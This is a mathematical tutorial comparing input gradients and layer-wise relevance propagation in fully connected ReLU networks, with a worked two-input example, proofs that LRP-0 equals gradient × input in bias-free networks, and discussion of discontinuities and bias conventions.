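# Input gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation in fully connected ReLU networks

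## Fully connected ReLU networks and the two backward passes

Input gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two methods for explaining one output of a neural network. Each gives an attribution, a score for every input feature (such as each pixel of an image) meant to express how much that feature mattered to the output for that particular input. Each needs a backward pass, a computation that starts at the output and works back through the layers to the inputs. The gradient's backward pass computes rates of change, ending with the rate at which the output would change if each input changed slightly. LRP's backward pass divides the output value among the neurons of each layer in turn, until each input has a portion of it.

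Input gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation are easiest to compare in a fully connected network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), where every neuron takes input from all neurons in the layer below and outputs zero when its summed input is negative. In such a network, both backward passes are chains of matrix products, which can be worked out by hand if the network is small. Most published measurements come from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, but the same algebra applies because a convolution is itself a matrix multiplication, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf noted in *When Explanations Lie* (2020).

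### The network, its masks and its linear regions

Write x for the input vector and set a_0 = x. Layer l has a weight matrix W_l, with one row per neuron, and a bias vector b_l. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the activations below it and adds its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, and for the whole layer at once

z_l = W_l a_(l−1) + b_l.

The ReLU keeps the positive pre-activations and sets the others to zero, which gives the activations a_l. The last layer, layer L, has no ReLU. In a classifier, it outputs one logit per class, a raw score that a softmax turns into a probability. An attribution concerns one logit at a time, so W_L denotes only the row of the last weight matrix for the chosen logit, and f(x) denotes the value of that logit.

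A ReLU is not linear, but we can write it exactly as a matrix multiplication. Let M_l be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer l whose pre-activation is positive and a 0 for each of the others. Then a_l = M_l z_l. We call M_l the activation mask, and its diagonal entries are binary gates, open (1) or closed (0). The network is non-linear only because the masks depend on x.

Suppose, then, that the masks stay fixed. Substituting one layer into the next gives

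a_1 = M_1 (W_1 x + b_1),

a_2 = M_2 (W_2 M_1 W_1 x + W_2 M_1 b_1 + b_2),

and so on up to the output:

f(x) = W_L M_(L−1) W_(L−1) … M_1 W_1 x + c.

The constant c is the sum of the biases, each multiplied by the weights and masks of the layers above it. The whole network reduces to an affine function, one matrix product applied to x plus a constant. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer, 2021) builds an attribution method on this form, starting from networks without biases, where c is zero and the function is linear.

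Each gate records the sign of one pre-activation, which is an affine function of x as long as the gates in earlier layers don't change. Each gate therefore restricts x to one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that share all their masks form a region with flat sides, called a linear region, and the input space divides into many of them. Inside a region, the affine formula is exact. At a border, one neuron switches on or off, and f stays continuous while its slope changes.

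On a border, a pre-activation is zero and the ReLU has no derivative. The definition of M_l closes the gate there by convention. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, give an example of a small network where one hidden neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero. The output is 6 whether the gate is open or closed, but its derivative with respect to one of the inputs is −1 with the gate closed and 0 with it open. The set of such inputs normally has zero volume, so a real input will rarely be in it. There are exceptions, for example when one ReLU feeds directly into another. The second pre-activation is then exactly zero whenever the first is negative, but the derivative is zero under either convention because the first gate is closed.

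### A network small enough to follow by hand

The running example is a network with two inputs, three neurons A, B and C in its first hidden layer, two neurons D and E in its second, one output and no biases. The rows of W_1 are (1, 1), (3, −1) and (1, −2). The rows of W_2 are (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 4, 1), and W_3 = (2, −1). The input is x = (1, 2).

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Pre-activation | Gate | Activation |
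|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1·1 + 1·2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3·1 − 1·2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1·1 − 2·2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1·3 − 1·1 + 1·0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E | −1·3 + 4·1 + 1·0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 2·2 − 1·1 | 3 | none | 3 |

So M_1 = diag(1, 1, 0), M_2 is the identity matrix, and f(x) = 3. With these gates D equals (x_1 + x_2) − (3x_1 − x_2) = −2x_1 + 2x_2, and E equals −(x_1 + x_2) + 4(3x_1 − x_2) = 11x_1 − 5x_2. Twice D minus E gives

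f(x) = −15x_1 + 9x_2.

The formula holds wherever A, B, D and E are on and C is off. These five conditions reduce to x_1 < x_2 < 2.2x_1, which is a wedge with its tip at the origin. The input (1, 2) lies inside the wedge, fairly near its upper edge.

### The input gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought gradient maps to deep image classifiers and credited Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers. They reasoned that if a class score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. For a deep network, they used a linear approximation of the score around the given image, whose weights are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. In a ReLU network, this approximation is exact within the linear region of x.

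The chain rule supplies the derivatives layer by layer. The derivative of z_l with respect to a_(l−1) is W_l, and that of a_l with respect to z_l is M_l. Multiplying these together, and transposing so that the gradient comes out as a column with one entry per input, gives

∇f(x) = W_1ᵀ M_1 W_2ᵀ M_2 … M_(L−1) W_Lᵀ.

The backward pass evaluates this from the right. W_Lᵀ holds the derivative of the output with respect to each activation in the top hidden layer. M_(L−1) sets the entries of the inactive neurons to zero, because a small change in a negative pre-activation leaves the activation at zero. Multiplying by W_(L−1)ᵀ then gives the derivative for each neuron one layer down, which is the sum of the masked derivatives of the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. Masks and transposed weights alternate until W_1ᵀ gives one number per input. The biases do not appear in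 the product, but they help determine which neurons are active.

The masks come from the forward pass, though other choices are possible. Simonyan and colleagues compared the gradient with the DeconvNet, an earlier visualisation method by Zeiler and Fergus, and found that the two agree except at the ReLU, where the DeconvNet removes negative values from the backward signal regardless of the forward pre-activation.

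For the running network the pass begins with W_3ᵀ = (2, −1), which M_2 leaves alone. Multiplying by W_2ᵀ gives (3, −6, 1) for A, B and C: one more unit of A would raise the output by 3, one more unit of B would lower it by 6, and one more unit of C would raise it by 1. C is off, so M_1 turns the vector into (3, −6, 0). Multiplying by W_1ᵀ gives the gradient,

∇f(x) = (−15, 9),

the same coefficients as in the affine formula.

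Raising x_1 from 1 to 1.01 confirms the entry for x_1. A becomes 3.01, B becomes 1.03, and C stays off at −2.99. D falls to 1.98 and E rises to 1.11, so the output is 3.96 − 1.11 = 2.85. It has dropped by exactly 0.15, fifteen times the step.

The gradient of −15 for x_1 is also a sum over paths. Gibaru and Nyiri state that, in general, each entry of the gradient is the sum, over every path from that input to the output, of the product of the weights and gates along the path. Four paths from x_1 are open, and their products are 1·1·2 = 2 through A and D, 1 through A and E, −6 through B and D, and −12 through B and E. The network's strong sensitivity to x_1 therefore comes mostly through B, especially through the large weight of 4 between B and E. The number of paths can grow exponentially with depth, but the backward pass computes the same total without listing them.

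The gradient does not give the effect of a large change. With x_2 held at 2, the slope of −15 applies while x_1 lies between about 0.91 and 2. Just below 0.91, neuron E switches off and the gradient becomes (−4, 4). Extrapolating from x to x_1 = 0 with the slope at x predicts an output of 18, but the network's actual output at (0, 2) is 4.

### Signed gradient, saliency map, gradient × input

Three different attributions have names containing the word "gradient", and papers do not always distinguish them. One is the signed gradient. Another is its absolute value, which Simonyan and colleagues plotted as a "saliency map"; for colour images they took the largest absolute derivative among a pixel's colour channels. They read the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, so the direction of the change does not matter. To check whether the maps highlight objects,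 they used them to build an object locator and entered it in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Its top-5 error was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, though their network was trained on class labels without object positions.

The last of the three is gradient × input, which multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its input. Ruiz and colleagues motivate it from the linear case as well. If y is the sum of terms c_i x_i, those terms are a natural set of scores. A fourth variant, the squared gradient, appears in the literature on sensitivity analysis, the older name for explanation by partial derivatives.

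| Attribution | x_1 | x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | −15 | 9 | −6 |
| Absolute gradient | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Squared gradient | 225 | 81 | 306 |
| Gradient × input | −15 | 18 | 3 |

x_1 is the more important input by absolute gradient, but x_2 is more important by the size of gradient × input, only because x_2 has the larger value. The two scores also have different units. A derivative is an amount of output per unit of input, so it depends on how the input is measured, whereas gradient × input is an amount of output. If x_2 were measured in units half as large, its value would be 4 instead of 2 and its derivative would be 4.5 instead of 9, but the product would still be 18.

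### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed a backward pass without derivatives in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It carries relevance, the part of the output that the method assigns to each neuron. The pass starts by setting the output neuron's relevance to the whole output, R_L = f(x), which is 3 in the running example. (If the network has several outputs, all except the one being explained start at zero.) It then goes down one layer at a time. For a neuron k with relevance R_k and a neuron j that feeds it, the method fixes a share t_jk and passes t_jk R_k, which Bach and colleagues call a message, from k to j. The relevance of j is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above.

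With the shares of layer l in a matrix T_l, one row per lower neuron and one column per upper neuron, a step of the pass is

R_(l−1) = T_l R_l,

and the relevances of the inputs are

R_0 = T_1 T_2 … T_L f(x).

T_l has the same shape as W_lᵀ, and the product has the same structure as the gradient's. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) uses this parallel to study LRP as a chain of modified gradient matrices. LRP's product differs from the gradient's in two ways. The entries of T_l generally depend on the activations as well as the weights, so the matrix changes continuously with x, even inside a linear region where the gradient is constant. There is also no mask between one T_l and the next, because relevance passes through each ReLU unchanged. An inactive neuron still receives no relevance under the usual rules,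 because they base each lower neuron's share on its contribution a_j w_jk, the product of its activation and the weight that connects it to the upper neuron. C has activation zero, so it contributes zero to both D and E and receives no relevance from either. Since the pass uses only activations and weights, it also works for activation functions that are not differentiable or not continuous, as Bach and colleagues pointed out.

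Conservation is the property that gives LRP its claim to divide up the output. It means that relevance has the same total in every layer:

f(x) = … = sum of R_l = sum of R_(l−1) = … = sum of R_0.

Total relevance is conserved from one layer to the next if the shares each neuron passes on add up to 1. In matrix terms, every column of T_l sums to 1, which is how Binder and colleagues define a conserving rule. The entries of T_l R_l then have the same sum as the entries of R_l, for any R_l. Gibaru and Nyiri compare the condition to Kirchhoff's current law, under which as much current leaves a junction as enters it. However, a share may be negative or larger than 1, so the columns of T_l are generally not sets of proportions in the everyday sense. Biases also contribute to the pre-activations, so either they receive a share of their own or the total at the inputs differs from f(x).

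Conservation alone does not determine the relevance scores. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and they give a deliberately poor example that splits the output in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions. In the top layer of the running network, D contributes 2·2 = 4 to the output and E contributes −1·1 = −1, for a total of 3. Splitting the 3 by absolute size gives D a relevance of 2.4 and E a relevance of 0.6. Splitting it in proportion to the signed contributions gives 4 and −1, and splitting it equally gives 1.5 each. All three conserve the total. Bach and colleagues object that the absolute rule gives every score the sign of the output, so nothing can count as evidence against the class. Here it assigns E a fifth of the output, even though E lowers the output.

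They also suggest requiring that, when a neuron has positive relevance, the larger of two positive contributions to it should receive at least as large a share as the smaller. This excludes some arbitrary splits, but the absolute version satisfies it. T_l therefore has to be chosen on other grounds, and each LRP rule corresponds to a different choice. The basic rule, LRP-0, uses the signed contributions, and in a ReLU network without biases its scores equal gradient × input.

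### How the output would respond and how it is made up

The two backward passes measure different things, and the difference already exists in a linear model, f(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d + b. The model's response to feature i is the derivative w_i, while the part of its output that comes from feature i is w_i x_i. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, stress that w_i is the same for every input, so it describes the model and not the particular input. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) criticizes squared and absolute weights for the same reason. It argues that, intuitively, a feature should count as relevant if the classifier reacts to it and the feature is present, but the weight covers only the reaction. If x_i is zero, feature i contributes nothing to the output,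 however large its derivative is.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) observes that sensitivity scores, the squared partial derivatives, sum to the squared length of the gradient, so they decompose how steep the function is at x. For the running network that total is 306, which does not explain why the output is 3. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that a sensitivity map of an image shows which pixels to change to raise or lower the network's score for the predicted class. This is useful for someone who wants to alter the decision, but it does not show what in the image produced the score.

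Decomposition has its own difficulty, which its advocates mention less often. It needs an output of zero to mean something, because dividing up an output of 3 explains why it is 3 and not 0. Bach and colleagues assume a classifier that decides by the sign of its output, so f(x) = 0 is the point of greatest uncertainty. A logit in a classifier with many classes has no such zero, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the amount that LRP has to distribute.

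One of the two reasons Bach and colleagues gave against using derivatives at x for their purpose was that the gradient may not lead to a nearby point where the output is zero. It may instead point towards a local optimum where the output still has the same sign. Whether this happens depends on the function. In the running network, f is zero on the line x_2 = (5/3)x_1, which passes through the same linear region as x, and a step straight against the gradient reaches the nearest zero, at about (1.15, 1.91). If the zeros lie outside that region, such a step is not guaranteed to reach one, and we should expect them to lie outside it in a deep network with many small regions.

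Their other reason was that a function's value at a point is not directly related to its derivative there. This is true of classifiers in general but too strong for a ReLU network without biases. In such a network c is zero, so by the affine formula f(x) equals the gradient times the input, summed over the features: −15·1 + 9·2 = 3.

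## The basic relevance rule in a network without biases

LRP-0, the basic rule, splits a neuron's relevance in proportion to the signed contributions that the neuron received. In a network without biases, the contributions to neuron k add up to its pre-activation z_k. The share of a lower neuron j is therefore t_jk = a_j w_jk / z_k, and its relevance is

R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) R_k,

with the sum over all neurons k in the layer above. The shares of each neuron's relevance add up to z_k / z_k = 1, so the rule conserves the total. The pass starts from the logit's own value, R_L = z_L = f(x).

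### LRP-0 on the running network

The easiest way to calculate the messages by hand is to first divide each neuron's relevance by its pre-activation. This gives the relevance per unit of contribution, which is then multiplied by each contribution to get the messages to the layer below.

| Neuron | Relevance | Pre-activation | Relevance ÷ pre-activation | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 to D, −1 to E |
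| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 to A, −2 to B, 0 to C |
| E | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 to A, −4 to B, 0 to C |
| A | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 to x_1, 6 to x_2 |
| B | −6 | 1 | −6 | −18 to x_1, 12 to x_2 |
| C | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 to x_1, 0 to x_2 |

The relevances are 4 and −1 for D and E; 9, −6 and 0 for A, B and C; and −15 and 18 for the inputs. They sum to 3 in every layer, and the input relevances equal gradient × input.

A message can have the opposite sign to the contribution it is based on. E lowers the output, so its relevance is negative. A contributes −3 to E, which lowers E's activation and therefore raises the output, so the message from E to A is +3.

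Much of the relevance cancels out in the constant total. The absolute values of the relevances add up to 3 at the output, 5 in the second hidden layer, 15 in the first and 33 at the inputs. This sum grows most at neurons whose inputs make contributions that nearly cancel. B's inputs contribute 3 and −2 to its pre-activation of 1, so its relevance of −6 becomes −18 for the first input and 12 for the second.

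### Why relevance is activation times derivative

The quotients in the table are 2 for D, −1 for E, 3 for A, −6 for B and 0 for C. They equal the masked derivatives from the gradient's backward pass. This is true in every ReLU network without biases, and the proof is by induction from the output downwards.

Let c_j be the derivative of f with respect to the activation a_j. We claim that R_j = a_j c_j for every neuron below the output. In the top hidden layer, the starting value f(x) cancels the denominator z_L, which leaves R_j = a_j w_j, where w_j is the weight from j to the output. Since the output is the weighted sum of these activations, c_j = w_j.

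Now suppose that the claim holds for layer l, so that R_k = a_k c_k for each of its neurons. Putting this into the rule gives, for a neuron j one layer down,

R_j = a_j Σ_k w_jk (a_k c_k / z_k).

If k is active, a_k equals z_k and the quotient in brackets is c_k. If the pre-activation of k is negative, a_k is zero and so is the quotient. The division by z_k therefore has the same effect as the binary gate m_k, the entry for k in the activation mask:

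R_j = a_j Σ_k w_jk m_k c_k.

By the chain rule, the sum is c_j, so the claim also holds for layer l − 1. At the inputs, where a_0 = x, the relevance of input i is therefore x_i times the partial derivative of f with respect to x_i.

When a pre-activation is exactly zero, the relevance and the denominator are both zero, so the rule needs a convention. Gibaru and Nyiri define relevance only on the active graph, which leaves out every hidden neuron whose value is zero. These neurons therefore pass on no relevance, which agrees with a mask that equals 0 when the pre-activation is zero.

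The output neuron has no gate, so it needs a different treatment. At the input (3, 5), D is 4 and E is 8, so the output is 2·4 − 8 = 0 and LRP-0 would have to divide a relevance of 0 by a pre-activation of 0. Gradient × input gives (−45, 45) there, and LRP-0 approaches these values as x approaches (3, 5). Setting the undefined quotient to zero would give every input zero relevance, so the natural choice is the quotient's limit, 1.

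The proof is even shorter in matrix form. The share matrix of LRP-0 is

T_l = diag(a_(l−1)) W_lᵀ diag(z_l)⁻¹.

In the product T_1 T_2 … T_L f(x), the inverse at the right end of each T_l stands next to the diagonal matrix at the left end of T_(l+1). Together they make diag(z_l)⁻¹ diag(a_l), which is the mask M_l. At the top, f(x) cancels z_L, and the result is

R_0 = diag(x) W_1ᵀ M_1 W_2ᵀ M_2 … M_(L−1) W_Lᵀ.

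Everything to the right of diag(x) is the gradient. The hidden-layer activations have cancelled, although each T_l depends on them. Ordinary backpropagation followed by multiplication by the input therefore gives the LRP-0 map of such a network.

### Three proofs and their assumptions

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) were the first to state the equality, in *Not Just A Black Box*, which introduced a competing method, DeepLIFT. They showed that across two stacked layers, the middle neuron's activation appears once as a factor and once as a denominator, so it cancels and leaves a product of weights. The last layer's denominator also cancels if each final neuron's relevance equals its activation. They treated inactive ReLUs and pooling units separately. Their version of LRP had a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by numbers near zero. They pointed out that gradient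 × input gives the exact limit as this constant goes to zero, which avoids the numerical problem.

The argument that gradient × input equals LRP-0 requires every linear piece of the activation function to lie on a line through the origin, as both pieces of the ReLU do. The claim that the equality holds for all piecewise-linear activations is therefore too broad. Consider a unit that copies its input up to 1 and outputs 1 for any larger input. At a pre-activation of 3, its slope is 0, so gradient × input assigns no relevance through it. LRP-0 still assigns relevance through it, because its activation divided by its pre-activation is 1/3.

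In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016), Kindermans, Müller and colleagues gave a full proof by induction, much like the one above. They restricted it to ReLU and max-pooling, where each pooling unit passes on its largest input, and they summed over active neurons only, which avoids dividing zero by zero. To cover biases, they treated each one as the weight of an extra input neuron with a constant value of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues likewise included the bias in the denominator. The equality then holds for the ordinary inputs, while the biases receive their own relevance.

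Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved a more general result in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For any activation function φ, LRP with a negligible stabiliser equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio φ(z)/z replaces the derivative φ′(z) at every neuron. For a ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1 when the neuron is active and both 0 when it is inactive, so LRP equals gradient × input. This equality fails for a sigmoid. Its value near z = 0 is about one half, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP maps of sigmoid networks concentrated on a few features, and they suspected that these large ratios were the cause.

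The gap also appears in newer architectures. Gibaru and Nyiri compared LRP-0 with gradient × input on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that uses the smooth GELU activation function, and found a rank correlation of only 0.12 between the two maps. The activation function does not account for the whole gap, because their LRP pass held the scale factors of the normalisation layers constant and the gradient calculation did not.

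### Homogeneity and the sum of the scores

When the network has no biases, the affine formula implies that the entries of gradient × input sum to f(x). The same result follows from the fact that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by that number.

Multiply the input by a positive number δ. Every pre-activation in the first layer is then δ times as large, so none of them changes sign, and every activation is δ times as large too. The same happens in each later layer, and the output satisfies

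f(δx) = δ f(x) for δ > 0.

Mathematicians call such a function positively homogeneous of degree 1. Differentiating both sides with respect to δ and then setting δ = 1 gives Euler's identity,

Σ_i x_i ∂f/∂x_i = f(x),

at every x where f has a derivative. In the running network, doubling the input to (2, 4) doubles the output to 6 and the map to (−30, 36), while the gradient stays at (−15, 9). The factor has to be positive. At (−1, −2) A and B are off and C is on, and the output is 3 again instead of −3.

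Samek and colleagues obtain the same decomposition from a Taylor expansion, which writes f(x) as the value of f at a reference point plus terms that depend on the difference between x and that point. They use δx as the reference point, with δ between 0 and 1. This point lies in the same linear region as x, so the expansion has no terms beyond the first order. In the running network, the value at the reference point is 3δ, and the first-order terms are −15(1 − δ) and 18(1 − δ). As δ goes to zero, the value at the reference point goes to zero and the first-order terms become the LRP-0 scores, −15 and 18.

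They object, however, that this reference point is usually far from x, fails to put the prediction in its proper context, and produces spurious negative scores. The running network partly supports this objection. Setting x_1 to zero raises the output from 3 to 4, so the presence of x_1 lowers the output by 1, but the relevance of x_1 is −15. Setting x_2 to zero lowers the output from 3 to −12, so the presence of x_2 raises the output by 15, but its relevance is 18. Shrikumar and colleagues describe gradient × input as a first-order approximation of the change in output when the input goes to zero. For both inputs together, the approximation is exact here because the straight path from x to the origin stays in one linear region. For a single input, it can be far off because removing that input alone moves x across region borders.

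### Integrated gradients from a zero baseline

A common remedy for the local character of the gradient is to average it along a path. Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues, uses the straight line from a chosen baseline x̄ to x. As Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write it, the score of input i is

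(x_i − x̄_i) ∫_0^1 ∂f/∂x_i (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property called completeness. Users often choose a baseline of zero, such as a black image.

In a ReLU network without biases, using a zero baseline removes the benefit of averaging. The path consists of the points αx, and all of them except the origin lie in the same linear region as x, so they have the same gradient. The origin is a single point and does not affect the integral, so the average is the gradient at x. Integrated gradients therefore gives x_i ∂f/∂x_i, which is also the LRP-0 map, and its scores add up to f(x) because f(0) = 0.

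The result depends on the baseline. With the baseline (0, 2), only x_1 changes along the path to (1, 2), so integrated gradients assigns x_1 the whole difference f(1, 2) − f(0, 2) = −1 and x_2 nothing. The map is (−1, 0) instead of (−15, 18).

DeepLIFT agrees with LRP-0 under similar conditions. It propagates differences between each neuron's activation at x and its activation at a reference input. Ancona and colleagues showed that if the network has no biases and its activation function is zero at zero, a zero reference input makes all the reference activations zero. Their proof concerns DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which replaces the slope at each neuron with the difference in its output divided by the difference in its input. With zero references this ratio is φ(z)/z, as in LRP. On a ReLU network without biases, these methods all compute the same product, so their agreement is not evidence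 that the resulting map is right.

### The multiplication by the input

Without biases, LRP-0 equals gradient × input, so it still differs from the gradient and from the gradient's absolute value. In the running example, LRP-0 and the saliency map rank the two inputs in opposite orders.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can change the map of an image considerably. Kindermans and colleagues trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLUs on handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. They added random noise with standard deviations from 0 to 0.8 and compared the maps by eye. Without noise, LRP-0 gave a crisp picture of the digit, partly because the background pixels were zero and so received no relevance. With more noise, the LRP-0 map deteriorated, while the gradient map, which had a noisy background from the start, stayed fairly stable. The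 comparison was preliminary and had no numerical score, but it shows that a sharp outline in an LRP-0 map may come from the image rather than from what the network has learned.

Their explanation starts from a linear neuron that has to detect a signal in data that also contain a distractor, a pattern unrelated to the task. The neuron's weights must cancel the distractor, so they depend on both the signal and the distractor. For example, let x_1 = s + n and x_2 = n, where s is the signal and n is the distractor. The weights (1, −1) recover s exactly. With s = 0.01 and n = 1, the input is (1.01, 1), the output is 0.01, and LRP-0 gives the scores (1.01, −1). x_2 contains no signal, but its score is 100 times as large as the output in magnitude.

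Kindermans and colleagues concluded that LRP-0 correctly decomposes the function that the network computes at x, but implicitly assumes data without noise or distractors. The scores correctly show that the network arrived at 0.01 by subtracting 1 from 1.01, but they mislead someone who wants to know which inputs carry the signal.

### Starting from the logit or from the probability

The first step of the proof needs the pass to start from the logit's own value, because only that value cancels the denominator z_L. Suppose that the pass starts from another number r at the same output neuron. Every message is proportional to the starting value, so the map becomes

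R_0 = (r / f(x)) diag(x) ∇f(x).

If r is the softmax probability of the class, the input scores sum to that probability instead of the logit. Their proportions stay the same, but they no longer equal gradient × input for the logit. If the logit is negative, the scores also change sign, because a probability is always positive.

They do not equal gradient × input for the probability either. To see the difference, add a second class to the running network with logit g = D + E. At x = (1, 2), g is 3, the same as f, so each class has a probability of one half. Starting LRP-0 at the first logit with r = 0.5 gives (−2.5, 3), which adds up to 0.5. The derivative of the probability, however, depends on both logits. With two classes it is p(1 − p)(∇f − ∇g), where p is the probability of the first class. The gradient of g is (9, −3), so gradient × input for the probability is

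0.25 · (−24·1, 12·2) = (−6, 6).

These scores add up to zero because scaling the input does not change the probability here. Scaling multiplies both logits by the same factor, so the two equal logits stay equal and the probability stays at one half. Unlike the logit, the probability is not a homogeneous function of the input.

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend computing the scores from the weighted sum before the final sigmoid or softmax. One reason is saturation, which they illustrate by applying DeepLIFT to a sigmoid of x_1 + x_2. At (100, 0), x_1 receives a score of 0.5. At (100, 100), each input receives only 0.25, because the sigmoid can't rise further and the two inputs share the same increase. If the scores are computed before the sigmoid, x_1 receives 100 in both cases.

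A single logit has the opposite weakness, since it includes evidence that favours every class equally and therefore doesn't affect the probabilities. For softmax outputs, Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract the average of the final weights over all classes from each class's final weights. In the example, the weights from D and E are (2, −1) for the first class and (1, 1) for the second, with an average of (1.5, 0). The adjusted weights for the first class are (0.5, −1), and gradient × input becomes (−12, 12). This is proportional to the result for the probability, as it always is with two classes. With more classes it generally isn't, because the derivative of the softmax uses an average weighted by the class probabilities, while the adjustment uses an equal average.

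### Jumps where a neuron switches on or off

Because the masks are binary, the scores can jump when a neuron switches on or off, even though conservation holds both before and after the switch. Take the neuron from the distractor example, now with a ReLU, so that f(x) = ReLU(x_1 − x_2). At (1.01, 1) the output is 0.01 and the map is (1.01, −1). At (0.99, 1) the neuron is off, so the output is 0 and the map is (0, 0). The output changes by only 0.01, but both scores change by at least 1.

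In LRP, the neuron's relevance shrinks to zero as x_1 − x_2 approaches zero from above, but the shares grow in magnitude without limit. At (1.01, 1) they are 101 and −100. The product of relevance and share stays close to 1 for x_1 and −1 for x_2 until the neuron switches off, then becomes zero. Ancona and colleagues note that the ratio φ(z)/z cannot become arbitrarily large near zero for a ReLU, even without a stabiliser. The relevance map therefore stays bounded here as the denominator shrinks, but it is discontinuous where the neuron switches off.

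Gibaru and Nyiri derived the size of the jump for general networks of linear, ReLU and max-pooling units. Consider a point x̄ where the pre-activation z_v of one hidden ReLU is zero and takes both signs nearby, while no other neuron is at a switching point. When v switches on, the LRP-0 score of input i changes abruptly by

Δ_i = x̄_i · (∂z_v/∂x_i) · (∂f/∂a_v),

with both derivatives taken at x̄. At x̄ itself, the map has the value that it approaches from the side where v is off. Without biases, the terms x̄_i ∂z_v/∂x_i add up to z_v, which is zero, so the jumps cancel over the inputs and the total relevance stays continuous. The step does not become smaller if the change in the input does, because its size depends on the contributions that cancel each other inside v and on how strongly v affects the output.

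The running network has such a point close to x. With x_1 held at 1, neuron E switches off when x_2 reaches 2.2. The map approaches (−15, 19.8) as x_2 approaches 2.2 from below, where E is on, and (−4, 8.8) from above, where E is off. Both pairs of scores sum to 4.8, the network's output at that point. The difference between them also follows from the formula. E's pre-activation has derivatives 11 and −5, and the output's derivative with respect to E is −1, so switching E on changes the scores by 1·11·(−1) = −11 and 2.2·(−5)·(−1) = 11. The relevance of x_1 therefore jumps by a factor of almost four, although the network's output is continuous.

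Gradient × input has the same jumps. In a network without biases, so does integrated gradients from a zero baseline, because its path stays in the region of x and never averages gradients from both sides of a border. LRP-z+, which propagates only positive contributions, is continuous at these points. A noise test by Gibaru and Nyiri on the convolutional network VGG-16 is consistent with this difference.

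## Networks with biases

Most trained networks have biases, so the entries of gradient × input generally do not add up to the output. Whether LRP-0 still equals gradient × input depends on how the rule treats each bias, which varies among authors and software packages.

### The bias terms of the affine formula

Inside one linear region, the network computes f(x) = ∇f(x) · x + c, and the constant c splits into one term per bias. A bias b_k enters the pre-activation z_k with a weight of 1, so the derivative of f with respect to b_k equals its derivative with respect to z_k. The gradient's backward pass computes this number anyway on its way down. For all the neurons of a hidden layer l together, it is the vector

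∂f/∂b_l = M_l W_(l+1)ᵀ M_(l+1) … M_(L−1) W_Lᵀ,

and for the output's own bias it is 1. The output is therefore

f(x) = ∇f(x) · x + Σ_l (∂f/∂b_l) · b_l.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) obtain this formula in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* by treating the biases as additional inputs. Multiplying x and all the biases by the same positive factor multiplies every pre-activation by that factor, so Euler's identity applies to the inputs and biases together.

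If neuron D of the running network has a bias of +1 and nothing else changes, its pre-activation at x = (1, 2) rises from 2 to 3 and the output rises from 3 to 5. The gates don't change, so the gradient is still (−15, 9) and gradient × input is still (−15, 18), which sums to 3. The remaining 2 in the output is the bias times the output's derivative with respect to it, 1·2. The network is also no longer homogeneous, since doubling the input to (2, 4) raises the output to 8, not 10.

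Gradient × input covers only the first part of the formula and omits the bias terms. The share of the output that LRP attributes to the biases depends on the rule, as Gibaru and Nyiri found on the convolutional network VGG-16. Batch-normalisation layers also introduce implicit biases by subtracting a running average from their input. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the explicit biases.

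### Keeping, omitting or spreading the bias

When neuron k has a bias b_k, the contributions from its inputs sum to z_k − b_k instead of z_k, so applying LRP-0 requires choosing which of the two to divide by and where to assign the bias's share of the relevance.

One convention keeps the bias as an extra neuron with the constant value 1 and the weight b_k. It receives the share b_k/z_k and passes nothing further down. Bach and colleagues give the amount left for the neurons below, which together receive

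R_k (1 − b_k/z_k).

At an active neuron, a positive bias absorbs part of the relevance R_k, while a negative bias adds to it, so that the neurons below receive more than R_k in total. The proof that LRP-0 equals gradient × input still works, because it relies only on a_k/z_k being 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The bias receives b_k R_k/z_k, and R_k/z_k is the derivative of f with respect to z_k. LRP-0 with bias neurons therefore reproduces the affine formula term by term. In the example, D has a relevance of 6 and a pre-activation of 3, so its relevance per unit of contribution is still 2. D sends 6 to A, −2 to B and 2 to its bias. The messages to A and B are the same as without the bias, and so is everything below them.

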